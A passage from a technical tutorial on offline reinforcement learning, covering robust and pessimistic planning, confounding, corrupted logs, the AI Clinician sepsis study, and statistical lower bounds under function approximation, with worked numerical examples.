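Q(s, a) = min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E_P[ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

If the sets contain the dynamics after deployment, the policy achieves at least its robust value. The choice of sets can change the plan. If every success rate could fall by 0.15, the worst cases are 0.45 for usual-x and 0.55 for new-x, so the planner still chooses new-x. If usual-x has been stable for years and could fall by only 0.02, its worst case is 0.58, and the planner switches to usual-x because new-x could still fall to 0.55.

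The equation uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately, a property called rectangularity. This keeps the computation simple but can make the plan too cautious. Suppose one of 20 steps may develop a 5% risk of failure, and nobody knows which. If it does, the chance of completing all 20 steps is 0.95. The robust plan is based on all 20 steps having that risk, which gives 0.95^20, or about 0.36.

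The confounding bounds for several steps are also a robust MDP, in which α and β define the sets. Bruns-Smith and Zhou show that the worst case is a weighted average of the observed mean, with weight α, and the mean of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes, with weight 1 − α. For new-x at Λ = 4, the worst fifth are all failures, so their mean is zero and the worst case is 0.625 × 0.58 = 0.36, as in the table. They argue that for confounding, an analyst should start from how people chose the actions, because there is no credible way to guess the transition sets directly. A set that allows for future change should not shrink as records accumulate, unlike the sets of models used by planners that are pessimistic about sampling error.

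Comparing early and late records can detect a change that happened during logging, if there are enough of them. With 450 usual-x episodes in each half of the log, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of about 0.03, so a fall of 0.15 would be obvious. With 22 or 23 new-x episodes in each half, the standard error is about 0.14, and the same fall could easily be due to chance. Detecting a change after the last record requires monitoring outcomes after deployment.

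### Recorded states that leave out relevant history

In an earlier example, the plan "a, then d" never occurred in the log, but the planner could evaluate it from records of d after b, because a and b led to the same state. Now suppose a is a drug that stays in the body and reacts with d, but the recorded state doesn't include whether the patient took a. The treatment d succeeds 90% of the time after b and 20% of the time after a. The planner estimates 90% for "a, then d", which is 70 percentage points too high. More records won't reduce this error, and C is still 2.

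Under partial observability, the recorded state merges two situations with different futures. This can happen even if nobody acted on hidden information.

Adding the previous action to the state solves the problem in principle. The log then has no records of d in the state "after a", so C is infinite and the planner can at least detect that it lacks evidence. Including more history makes the Markov condition more plausible but worsens coverage. If the logging policy chose between two actions with equal probability, each past action added to the state can double C.

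Importance sampling, which reweights whole episodes, avoids the problem because it doesn't use states to combine pieces of different episodes. It still requires that the actions were chosen using only information in the recorded history. Jiang and Xie give its error as order V_max · √(C_A^H · log(1/δ)/n), where C_A is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a single action. If the recorded actions were chosen between two options by coin toss, and the policy being evaluated always takes the same one, C_A^H is about a million over 20 steps. The error shrinks with more records, but very slowly.

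Bruns-Smith and Zhou test the Markov condition by checking whether adding one more past step improves predictions of the next recorded state. An improvement is evidence against the condition, but a lack of improvement is weaker evidence that it holds. In the drug example, the test would find no improvement because the log contains no cases of d after a.

The test also gives some information about confounding. Under technical conditions, Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that the recorded states are Markov exactly when the hidden confounders are memoryless, meaning they depend on the past only through the current recorded state. A patient's passing discomfort may be memoryless, but socioeconomic status usually isn't, because it persists and medical records capture it poorly. A log that passes can still be confounded, but the robust method above then applies. If a log fails even when the state includes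 several past steps, Bruns-Smith and Zhou recommend better measurement or modeling the hidden state.

### Records that depend on one another

Dependence usually leaves b at zero and makes n smaller than it looks, so margins of error that assume independent records are too narrow.

Suppose nine clinicians each carried out five of the 45 new-x episodes, and outcomes under the same clinician have a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records per clinician and ρ is the correlation. This gives 45/1.8 = 25 effective records, so the margin of error grows by about a third. If one clinician carried out all 45, there would be 4.6 effective records, and a million episodes from that clinician would give no more than five. The error shrinks as more clinicians contribute, so the planner should count clinicians as well as episodes. Resampling whole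 clinicians or hospitals, instead of single records, shows how large this effect is.

Adaptive collection is a different kind of dependence, in which earlier outcomes influence later actions. Suppose 1,000 clinicians each try a treatment with a true success rate of 0.50. They give it up if it fails on their first patient, and otherwise try it once more. The average of the clinicians' own success rates is about 0.375, because those who start with a failure never try again, and adding more clinicians doesn't shrink this error. Pooling the records avoids it, giving about 750 successes in 1,500 trials, which matches the true rate of 0.50.

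Ordinary confidence limits also need adjusting, since they assume that the number of records was fixed in advance. The planner can make the limit hold for every possible count at once. For up to 1,000 episodes, this changes the ln(160) in the earlier margins to ln(160,000) and widens the margin for new-x from ±0.24 to ±0.36. The wider margin still shrinks with more new-x records. To detect adaptive collection, the planner can check whether a clinician's previous outcome predicts the next action.

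### Corrupted records

Coding errors, faulty sensors and tampering can all put false records in a log, and these do more damage where the log has fewer episodes. Changing ten successes to failures among the 900 usual-x episodes lowers the observed success rate from 0.61 to 0.60. The same ten changes among the 45 new-x episodes lower the rate from 0.71 to 0.49. In both cases the shift is εC, where ε is the corrupted fraction of the whole log, here 1%. Five such changes to the new-x episodes are enough to make new-x look worse than usual-x.

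Corruption does more harm when coverage is poor, because an attacker can concentrate on the rarest records. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) use this in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* to prove that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than order dHε. Here H is the horizon, ε is the fraction of records corrupted, and d is the number of features, or the number of state-action pairs if each has its own feature. The bound holds for any data distribution, because at least one of the d pairs must have at most 1/d of the records. With 1,000 pairs, corrupting 0.1% of the log can make one pair's records worthless.

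For a log that covers every feature direction, their robust version of value iteration has a gap of order

H^2.5 · poly(d)/(ξ√n) + H³ε/ξ,

if the reward noise is moderate. Here ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance. The first term vanishes with more data and the second remains. On the example log, ξ is 0.005 at the second step, so 1% corruption makes ε/ξ equal to 2, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. If the log were split evenly among the four plans, ε/ξ would be 0.04.

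When the log covers only a comparator policy, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that grows like √(Cε), ignoring factors of H and d. Halving this part of the bound therefore requires cutting the corruption ε to a quarter. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to problems with more features than records. If only s of the features matter, the bound depends on s instead of d, up to logarithmic factors.

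These results assume that a fixed fraction of the log is corrupted, but if the total amount of corruption stays fixed while the log grows, its effect disappears. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves that corruption widens the gap by an amount proportional to ζ/n, where ζ measures total corruption and n is the size of the log, so corruption up to about √n leaves the usual rate unchanged. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives a lower bound for linear MDPs that also grows as coverage gets worse.

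Zhang and colleagues prove that, under partial coverage, the planner must know an upper bound on ε, the fraction of records that have been altered. Their proof uses two actions. Suppose the first makes up 5% of a large log and always succeeds in it, while the second succeeds half the time. The first action is better if the log is clean, but it may never succeed if someone has altered 5% of the records. Any method that finds the best action on clean logs must choose the first, so if the log is corrupt, its success rate can be 0.50 lower than the second action's.

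The most direct test is to check the log against its original sources, and it works best on rare actions. If five new-x outcomes are false, a random check of 100 records has a 0.59 probability of missing all five, while checking all 45 new-x records finds them.

### Learning sepsis treatment from hospital records

Several of these problems can occur together, as in the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to organ failure, and doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed the system on 17,083 admissions from one US teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, 2018).

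They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's data into four-hour blocks and used 48 recorded variables to group the blocks into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of two treatments gave 25 actions. The reward was 100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying. They solved the estimated MDP for 500 different groupings of the data and chose the policy whose value had the highest 95% lower confidence limit on held-out patients. They estimated this value with weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's recommendations.

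On the test hospitals, the median estimate was 84.5 (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7) for the learned policy and 56.9 (54.7 to 58.8) for the clinicians. The ranges are far apart, but they came from resampling patients, so they reflect sampling error and don't include b.

Patients received close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time, so both doses matched at most 36% of the time. If matches were independent between blocks, only about 170 of the 79,073 patients would have matched for a full day, and probably none for three days. Matches cluster within patients, so the actual numbers should be higher, but the comparison still depends heavily on a small and unusual group.

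Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations, which Komorowski and colleagues presented as further validation. Confounding could produce the same pattern. Only patients who receive a lot of vasopressor can be far above the recommended dose, and doctors give the most to the sickest patients. The recorded variables account for some of that severity, but probably not all.

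The paper reported other mismatches. The test data recorded hospital mortality instead of 90-day mortality, and the exclusions removed about a quarter of eligible patients. The system also used some laboratory results before clinicians would have had them. Jeter and colleagues published a critique in 2019, and Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied the same year with more detail on their methods in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

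Bruns-Smith and Zhou later analysed sepsis data from the same database as the development cohort. Adding one past time step improved predictions of the next state at 13 of 17 time points, and adding a second did so at 8 of 16, so the usual state, built from a single time block, was not Markov. Adding a third and fourth showed no clear benefit. Leaving out recorded variables one at a time changed the odds of treatment by a factor of at most 1.42 in 90% of cases and at most 2.48 in 99%. As they raised Λ from 1 to 2.5, the recommended treatments shifted from fluids alone towards vasopressors. They offer this as a reason for caution, not as medical advice.

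A further experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used 24 patient scenarios to study how the system's suggestions affect the doses doctors prescribe. Such an experiment can show whether doctors would follow the policy, but not whether their patients would live longer. The 2018 paper called for clinical trials to answer the second question.

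## Choosing a value-function or model class, and when coverage is not enough

The AI Clinician could estimate transition probabilities by counting because its developers had grouped patients into 750 states. Grouping allows generalisation because every patient in a group gets the same estimated values, so one patient's records inform decisions about another. More generally, a planner chooses a function class F, such as all linear functions of some features or all functions a given neural network can represent, and uses the data to pick one function from it.

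The earlier coverage bound relied on strong assumptions about F. Without them, good coverage can be nearly worthless.

### Realizability and Bellman completeness

Realizability means that the function class F contains the true value function, which is Q^π for evaluating a policy π and Q* for finding the best one. In ordinary prediction, realizability and good coverage are enough because the data contain direct observations of the quantity being predicted. In multi-step planning, each record contains only the immediate reward and the next state, so the planner has to estimate the value of later rewards.

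Fitted Q-evaluation estimates a policy's value function in rounds. Each round gives every record a target, the reward plus γ times the previous function's value at the next state, and then picks the function in the class F that best fits the targets. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1996 that the estimates can diverge. Jiang and Xie point out that this can happen even with unlimited data, when every round finds the best fit exactly and F is a one-dimensional linear class that contains the true function.

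A process with two states is enough to show it. The policy moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there, and every reward is 0, so the true values are 0. The class gives state 1 the value θ and state 2 the value 2θ, which is correct at θ = 0. Let γ = 0.9. Both states lead to state 2, so both targets are 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ. No function in the class has the same non-zero value in both states, so the fit is a compromise. With half the records in each state, it minimises

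(θ′ − 1.8θ)² + (2θ′ − 1.8θ)²,

which gives θ′ = 1.08θ. Starting from θ = 1, the estimate reaches about 2,200 after 100 rounds. Coverage is good, since a policy that starts in state 1 has 10% of its occupancy there and 90% in state 2, so C is only 1.8. If the records had the same 10/90 split, each round would multiply θ by 0.92 and the estimates would converge to 0.

Bellman completeness rules out this failure because an exact step of dynamic programming from any function in F then gives another function in F. The class therefore always contains the function that each round of regression should fit. The class in the example is not complete, since the exact step turns the values (θ, 2θ) into (1.8θ, 1.8θ), which lies outside it.

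The planner could avoid the rounds by searching F for the function with the smallest Bellman error. This works in the two-state example, where the next state is certain, but random transitions bias the error estimate. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, without discounting, and half the records start in the first state. The true values are 0.5, 1 and 0. If the planner compares each prediction with the single outcome in the record, the true values have an average squared error of 0.25 in the first state and 0 in the others, or 0.125 over all records. The wrong values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 have a squared error of 0.0625 in every state, so the planner would choose them even with unlimited data. A simulator could remove this bias by drawing two independent next states. For a fixed log, Antos and colleagues proposed using a second function class to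 estimate the error added by randomness, then subtracting it. That class must contain the exact Bellman update of every function in F, and if it is F itself, the requirement is Bellman completeness again.

Enlarging a function class can break completeness, whereas in ordinary prediction it never moves the best available function further from the truth. In the two-state process, a class containing only the zero function is complete, because the exact step from zero gives zero. Adding the other functions of the form (θ, 2θ) breaks completeness, and adding all other functions of the two states restores it. A larger neural network can therefore violate the assumption more than a smaller one, which also makes it hard to select between candidate value functions.

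Some structures guarantee completeness. Grouped states have it if all members of a group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each other group. Grouping patients with similar measurements but different prognoses would violate this condition. A planner with a list of candidate models can also build an approximately complete class by applying each model's exact update to every function in the class, adding the results to the class, and repeating this about once per step of the process. With 1,000 models and 20 steps, the class has about 1,001²⁰ functions. Error bounds depend on the logarithm of that number, which is about 138, compared with 6.9 for the models alone, so the same guarantee requires about 20 times as many records.

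### Errors that grow at every step

The divergence of fitted Q-evaluation is a fault of one method. Lower bounds show what no method can do.

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes much more than realizability. In its setting, every policy's Q function is linear in d known features, and at each of H steps the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance is 1/d, the highest possible value for features of length at most 1. Even so, estimating a policy's value to within a constant error takes on the order of (d/2)^H records.

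In the construction, each step has k = d/2 ordinary states and one special state. From an ordinary state, the first action leads to the next step's special state, and the second leads to the next step's ordinary state in the same column. The log contains every pair of ordinary state and action equally often, but no special states. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the ordinary states' vectors for the first action, divided by √k. If the first action is worth v in every ordinary state, linearity makes the special state worth √k · v. One step earlier, the first action leads to this special state, so it is also worth √k · v, and the special state at that step is worth k · v. Over H steps, the factor multiplying v grows to k^(H/2).

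The only informative rewards in the log come at the last step. They are +1 or −1, with a mean of either 0 or k^(−H/2), and the policy's value from the first special state is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With d = 8 and H = 10, the value doubles at every step, so the planner has to distinguish a mean of 0 from a mean of 1/1,024. That takes on the order of a million records, or about a trillion if H = 20.

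The density ratio C is infinite here because the log has no special states. In the earlier dose example, a straight line could fill a gap like this without losing accuracy. Over many steps, small extrapolation errors multiply unless the class is complete. Wang and colleagues also give a bound without completeness, in which the squared error grows with the product of the distribution-shift factors, one for each step. Over twenty steps, a factor of 1.1 per step gives a product of 6.7, and a factor of 2 gives about a million.

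The result also applies to choosing a policy. If the first decision is between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard process, choosing well requires knowing whether the process is worth 0 or 1.

### Rewards hidden in a small region

A few records of the special states would solve that problem by revealing their rewards. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) constructs problems where a few well-chosen records are not enough. An oracle that knows every possible environment, but not which one is real, chooses the state-action pairs for the log. The log then gives the exact reward and transition probabilities at each pair, as unlimited records would. Even with this log, and with Q* linear in known features, the planner needs about (1/(1 − γ))^d different pairs.

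At the start, the planner can take a safe action worth 1/2 or choose any vector a of length at most 1 with no negative entries. If it chooses a, the process moves to a second state with probability min(a·w/γ, 1), where w is a hidden vector of length 1, and otherwise ends. The same vectors are available in the second state. In one environment, choosing a pays max(a·w − γ, 0). In the other, every vector pays 0. Q*(a) is therefore a·w in the first environment and 0 in the second, so the best action is w in the first and the safe action in the second.

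The two environments differ only where a·w exceeds γ, which for γ = 0.99 means vectors a within about 8 degrees of w. In high dimensions, covering every direction this closely takes an enormous number of vectors.

An online learner can work out w from the transition probabilities of d actions and then try w itself. An offline planner may also be able to work out w from the log, but it can't add the one reward the log is missing. For γ = 0.99 and d = 21, the online learner needs 22 policies, while the bound for an offline planner is about 13 trillion pairs.

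This obstacle is specific to processes without a fixed end. With a fixed horizon and exact feedback, dH well-chosen pairs are enough.

### Covering every policy

Poor coverage could still explain Zanette's result. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that no data distribution has a bounded C for that family of environments. They also prove Chen and Jiang's 2019 conjecture that realizability is not enough even when C is small for every policy.

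Their problems have two actions, a C of at most 16 for all policies, and a class of two functions that contains the Q function of every policy. Any method given fewer than order S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states, has an optimality gap proportional to 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible order. If 100 yes-or-no measurements describe a state, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, and S^(1/3) is about 11 billion.

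The proof relies on "over-coverage", meaning that the log includes states no policy can reach. These states don't affect any policy's value, but they create misleading correlations with the reachable ones. If the number of states is very large, the planner can't identify the true dynamics.

Real logs come from policies, so they can't contain unreachable states. For such logs, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound of order

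min{ S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1 − γ)) }.

The middle term is only 4 at C = 64, so this bound is not restrictive at moderate C, but the term grows to about a million at C = 640.

*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* showed that realizability of Q* is enough under a stronger coverage condition. The probability of moving to any state, from any state and action, must be at most C times that state's share of the data. In the running example, "new" always leads to "after new", which makes up 5% of the second-step records, so this C is at least 20.

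In all of these lower bounds, the planner receives only separate steps, or exact rewards and transition probabilities for chosen pairs. Whole episodes contain more information because they link early actions to later states. But Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues proved in 2024 that realizability and a bounded C are not enough for policy evaluation even with whole episodes. They convert a hard problem with separate steps into one with whole episodes by adding steps at which the logging policy often reshuffles the state.

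### Four functions and a coefficient of 2

With Bellman completeness and coverage of every policy, fitted Q-iteration works. Since few logs cover every policy, the practical question is whether completeness also works when the log covers only the best one. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that it doesn't, using the following process:

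1. The planner chooses u or v. One of them pays 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in group A. The other pays 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in group B. Each group has m states.
2. These middle states have only one action, which pays 0. It leads from group A to the state s_A and from group B to the state s_B.
3. The planner chooses x, y or z. Action z pays 0 at s_A and 1 at s_B. One of x and y is a trap that pays −2 in both states, and the other pays 1 at s_A and 0 at s_B.

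The planner doesn't know which first action leads to group B, which middle states belong to it, or whether x or y is the trap. The best plan is to take the first action with the higher reward and then z, for a total of 3/2 + Δ.

Someone who knew the trap could get a final reward of 1 at either s_A or s_B, so Q* is 1 in every middle state. The class therefore needs only four functions, one for each combination of the better first action (u or v) and the trap (x or y). The class is also complete, because applying the exact Bellman backup to any final-step function gives 1 in every middle state, applying it again gives the true first reward plus 1, and both results match functions in the class.

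The log contains u and v equally often, and always z at the end. C is 2 for the best plan.

Since x and y never occur in the log, the data doesn't show which is the trap. Choosing between them at random gives an average return of −0.5 at s_A and −1 at s_B, so z is better in both states. But once the planner chooses z, reaching s_B is worth 1 more than reaching s_A, so it must identify which first action leads to s_B.

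The planner can find out by comparing the first rewards, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records, or by looking for a middle state that appears in two records, one showing that u led to it and another showing that it led to s_B. With n records of each kind, the expected number of such matches is n²/(2m). For two million middle states and n = 100, that is 0.005, and it takes about 1,400 records of each kind to expect one match. For 2¹⁰⁰ middle states, it takes about 10¹⁵ of each kind.

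Without either clue, the planner has to guess, and its expected gap is (1 + Δ)/2. If Δ = 0.001, the two first actions differ in Q* by only 0.001, but confusing them reduces the value by about 1. Q* is calculated with the best final choice at s_A, which the planner can't safely make.

To get a bound for any small gap ε, Liu and colleagues let the process enter this example with probability 4ε and otherwise pay nothing. The number of records needed is then at least of order

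(1/ε) · min{ √S, 1/Δ² }.

Whole episodes would solve the original example, because each one shows where its first action led. The harder version uses the reshuffling idea from Jia and colleagues to add middle steps, each with two actions. One action moves to a random state in the same group. The other, a reshuffle, has a penalty of 2 and moves to a random state in either group. The logging policy picks each action half the time, whereas the best plan never reshuffles. All middle states remain equally common, so C is at most 4. But an episode links the first action to the final state only if it contains no reshuffle, which happens about once in a million episodes when there are 20 such steps.

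### Estimation error and decision complexity

In this example, the planner's estimate of Q* is almost perfect. Along the best plan's path, every function in the class satisfies the Bellman equation to within Δ. Liu and colleagues therefore split the optimality gap into two parts, one for estimating Q* and one for choosing a policy under the remaining uncertainty.

Let F_conf be the set of functions that the data have not ruled out. Any environment whose Q* belongs to this set could be the real one. For an environment M, let D(M) be the largest squared average Bellman error in M of any function in F_conf, measured along M's own best policy. Now imagine a game. The planner picks a policy, possibly at random, and an opponent picks the environment that makes the planner's gap as large as possible, minus a penalty λD(M). The value of this game is the decision complexity:

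min over policies, max over M of [ gap in M − λ · D(M) ].

If F_conf contains the true Q*, the real environment M* is one of the opponent's options. Its gap minus λD(M*) can't exceed the value of the game, so

gap ≤ decision complexity + λ · D(M*).

The last term is the estimation error D(M*) multiplied by λ. With a complete class, D(M*) shrinks in proportion to C/n, where C is the coefficient of the best policy.

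Online versions of this idea measure disagreement along the learner's own policy, which produces new data, but the offline version has to measure it along each environment's best policy.

A one-step example shows how the two parts differ. Suppose two functions remain. One gives action x a reward of 1 and action y a reward of 0, and the other swaps these rewards. Both give a third action z a reward of 0.99. The planner can't identify the correct function, but choosing z loses only 0.01 under either one, so the decision complexity is at most 0.01. In the four-function example with Δ = 0.001, the estimation error is at most 0.000001, but no policy is safe in every environment, and the decision complexity is about 0.5 unless λ is very large.

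### Making the decision easier

Positive results therefore require limits on both the decision complexity and the estimation error. Liu and colleagues give three conditions for limiting each, and any condition for one works with any condition for the other. Earlier papers had covered two of the nine combinations.

**A value gap** is the smallest difference in Q*, over all states, between the best action and the next best. If it is large, a nearly correct function still ranks the best action first. With the best choice of λ, the bounds of Liu and colleagues combine to

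optimality gap ≤ (2H / value gap) · √(estimation error).

In the running example, the value gap is 0.10 and H is 2, so the factor in front of the square root is 40. In the four-function example, the value gap is Δ and the square root of the estimation error can also be Δ, so the bound can be 2H, which is too loose to be useful. Chen and Jiang proved a similar result in 2022, but their method required knowing the value gap or interacting with the environment.

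The condition must hold in every state, including rare ones. It fails for continuous actions such as doses, because a slightly different dose has almost the same value. For linear Q*, Liu and colleagues replace it with a curvature condition, which requires the value to fall by at least a set amount as the action moves away from the best one.

**Regularisation** subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy departs from a reference policy. The best policy then changes smoothly with the estimated values, so small errors in estimating Q* change behaviour only slightly. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of records needed grows like 1/ε², whereas an earlier analysis by Uehara and colleagues gave 1/ε⁴. But the constants are very large. With 20 steps and a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight 1, the bound multiplies the root of the estimation error by about 1.9 million.

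Regularisation also changes which policy counts as best. If the reference policy in the four-function example is the logging policy, x and y are no longer available. The middle states are then worth 0 in group A and 1 in group B, so none of the original four functions is still correct. The planner would need a class that represents the possible divisions of the states into groups. The logarithm of the number of divisions is about 1.4m, so the number of records required by a typical bound again grows with the number of states.

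### Making estimation easier

**Realizable density ratios** can replace completeness. Let w(s, a) be the ratio of the best policy's occupancy to the data distribution. Then the data average of

w(s, a) · [ f(s, a) − r − max over a′ of f(s′, a′) ]

is proportional to the average Bellman error of f along the best policy. Nothing inside the average is squared, so a single next state per record is enough. The planner doesn't know w, but if it has a class W that contains w, it can discard any f for which some function in W gives a large average. Zhan and colleagues used realizable density ratios and regularisation in 2022 to obtain a guarantee with single-policy coverage. In the four-function example, w is positive in group B and zero in group A, so W would also have to represent the division into groups.

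**Low-rank dynamics** guarantee completeness for linear functions. In a low-rank MDP, the transition probabilities have the form P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·ψ(s′), with d features in φ. For any function f, the expected value of the next state is

φ(s, a) · [ Σ over s′ of ψ(s′) · max over a′ of f(s′, a′) ],

which is linear in φ. If rewards are linear in φ too, the exact step of any function is linear in φ, so the linear class is complete. According to Liu and colleagues, Golowich and Moitra proved in 2024 that for linear classes, completeness, realizability of Q* and single-policy coverage are enough, although the same combination fails for general classes.

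The planner needs φ, or at least a small class of candidates for it. The dynamics of the four-function example already have low rank, since each first action has one distribution of next states and each group leads to one final state. But φ must differ between the two groups, so a planner given φ could use it to identify the group of each middle state.

A broader condition, low Bellman rank, requires only that the average Bellman errors of different policies have a low-dimensional structure. Offline planning under this condition needs an unusual log, with pairs of independent records from the same logging policy and many logging policies in the data. The features of these policies must also cover those of the best policy. Liu and colleagues prove that dropping either requirement can make the number of records needed grow faster than any polynomial. A planner who merges logs from several clinicians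 would therefore benefit from tracking who produced each record.

### Representing the values of every candidate policy

The class can contain the Q function of every candidate policy, rather than only Q*. Jiang and Xie describe a guarantee for this case that needs completeness and coverage only for the comparator policy. For each policy, a pessimistic planner keeps all functions with a small Bellman error on the data and takes the lowest value among them. The policy's true Q function has no Bellman error, so with high probability it stays in the set and the lowest value is a valid lower bound. Completeness is needed only for the comparator, to keep its lower bound close to its true value.

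This guarantee holds for any well-covered comparator, even if the log doesn't cover the best policy. A class that represents only Q* can't give the same guarantee. Liu and colleagues show this by changing the first rewards in their example so that u's mean reward is always 0.1 higher than v's. The value gap is now large, and the planner soon learns that u has the higher mean reward, but not whether u or v leads to group B. The plan that reaches s_B and takes z has a C of 2, yet the planner's return can be well below that plan's.

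The four functions are again too few to represent the value of every policy, because the values of policies that end with z differ between the groups.

A model class is another option. Uehara and Sun proved in 2021 that single-policy coverage is enough if the class contains the true model. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models, which is also about 1.4m in the four-function example.

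Data logged as whole episodes can help when the function class has more structure. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) lists a result by Tkachuk and colleagues for such data, assuming coverage of every policy and Q functions that are linear in d known features for every policy. The optimality gap is of order C²d²H^(7/2)/√n. The negative result of Jia and colleagues allows more general function classes, so the two results are consistent. The bound is polynomial but far from practical. With C = 4, d = 10 and H = 10, reducing it to 1 takes about 26 trillion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

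The table lists the main combinations. "Yes" means the number of records needn't grow with the number of states, except through the size of the class.

| Coverage | Class and other assumptions | Enough? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible feature covariance | Q^π linear for every policy | No, order (d/2)^H records | Wang and colleagues |
| Best pairs chosen in advance | Q* linear, no fixed end | No, about (1/(1 − γ))^d pairs | Zanette |
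| Every policy, C ≤ 16 | Q^π in the class for every policy | No, order S^(1/3) records | Foster and colleagues |
| Every policy, whole episodes | Q^π in the class, policy evaluation | No | Jia and colleagues |
| Best policy, C = 2 | Q* in the class, completeness | No, order min{√S, 1/Δ²}/ε records | Liu and colleagues |
| Every single transition | Q* in the class | Yes | *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* |
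| Every policy | Q* in the class, completeness | Yes | Chen and Jiang |
| Every policy, whole episodes | Q^π linear for every policy | Yes | Tkachuk and colleagues |
| Comparator policy | Q^π in the class for every policy, completeness for the comparator | Yes | Jiang and Xie |
| Best policy | Q* linear, completeness | Yes | Golowich and Moitra |
| Best policy | Q* in the class, completeness or realizable density ratios, and a value gap or regularisation | Yes | Liu and colleagues |
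| Best policy | True model in the model class | Yes | Uehara and Sun |

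## Planning with lower confidence bounds

The planner that chose new-y treated a success rate from five episodes as equally reliable as one from 900. A planner that uses lower confidence bounds (LCBs) subtracts a margin of error from each estimate, then picks the plan with the highest lower bound. A plan with few records therefore needs a much higher observed rate to be chosen. An upper confidence bound (UCB) adds the margin instead, which suits an online learner that can correct its mistakes.

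The table lists the lower and upper bounds computed from the earlier Hoeffding margins for the example log. The bounds hold for all four plans at once with 95% confidence.

| Plan | Observed rate | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual-x | 0.61 | 0.053 | 0.557 | 0.663 |
| usual-y | 0.48 | 0.225 | 0.255 | 0.705 |
| new-x | 0.71 | 0.237 | 0.474 | 0.949 |
| new-y | 0.80 | 0.712 | 0.088 | 1.000 |

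The planner picks usual-x. Its true gap is 0.10, compared with 0.40 for new-y.

### Why only the comparator's uncertainty matters

Let L(π) be the lower bound for policy π, b(π) its margin, and π̂ the policy with the highest lower bound. If every estimate is within its margin of the truth, then for any comparator policy π_c,

V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π_c) − L(π̂) ≤ V(π_c) − L(π_c) ≤ 2b(π_c).

The first step holds because π̂'s true value is at least its lower bound, and the second because no policy has a higher lower bound than π̂. The third holds because the comparator's estimate is at most b(π_c) below its true value, and its lower bound is b(π_c) below the estimate. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) believe the inequality was already folklore and note that it holds for any data-driven optimisation problem.

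The result does not depend on the margins of the other policies. By contrast, a planner that picks the highest observed average has a gap of at most b(π_c) + b(π̂), which is 0.95 for new-y against new-x. For UCB, the gap is at most 2b(π̂), or 1.42, which is useless because success rates can't differ by more than 1.

With new-x as the comparator, the LCB planner's gap is at most twice new-x's margin of 0.237, or 0.475. A slightly worse comparator with more records can give a tighter limit. Usual-x is 0.10 below the best plan and has a margin of 0.053, so the gap is at most 0.10 + 2 × 0.053 = 0.206. But both calculations use the true success rates to identify the best plan or its advantage. The log alone shows only that usual-x succeeds at least 55.7% of the time. Some plan could succeed every time, so the limit that can be guaranteed from the log is 1 − 0.557 = 0.443.

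If the same logging policy kept running and the observed rates settled at their true values, the planner would switch to new-x after about 3,400 episodes, when the log held about 153 episodes of new-x. If all the additional episodes were usual-x, the planner would never switch.

### Pessimistic value iteration

In a longer process, the planner can subtract a penalty at every step. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this method pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). It works backwards from the last step, computing

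Q̂_h(s, a) = r̂_h(s, a) + Σ over s′ of P̂_h(s′ | s, a) · V̂_{h+1}(s′) − Γ_h(s, a),

where r̂ and P̂ are estimates from the log and Γ is the penalty. In each state, PEVI chooses the action with the highest Q̂ and passes that value back to the previous step, replacing it with zero if it is negative.

The penalty must be at least as large as the error in the estimated Bellman step, at every state and action, with high probability. Let e_h(s, a) be the exact Bellman step applied to V̂_{h+1}, minus Q̂_h(s, a). Jin and colleagues show that the gap of any policy built from estimated values has three parts:

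gap = −Σ E_π̂[e_h] + Σ E_π*[e_h] + Σ E_π*[Q̂_h(s, π*) − Q̂_h(s, π̂)].

They call the first part spurious correlation, because it becomes large when chance makes the chosen policy look good. The second is the uncertainty about the best policy, and the third compares the two policies' actions under the planner's own estimates. The example log gives these values:

| Part of the gap | Highest average (new-y) | Lower bound (usual-x) |
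|---|---|---|
| Error along the chosen policy, sign reversed | 0.500 | −0.043 |
| Error along the best policy | −0.011 | 0.226 |
| Estimated advantage of the best policy's actions | −0.089 | −0.083 |
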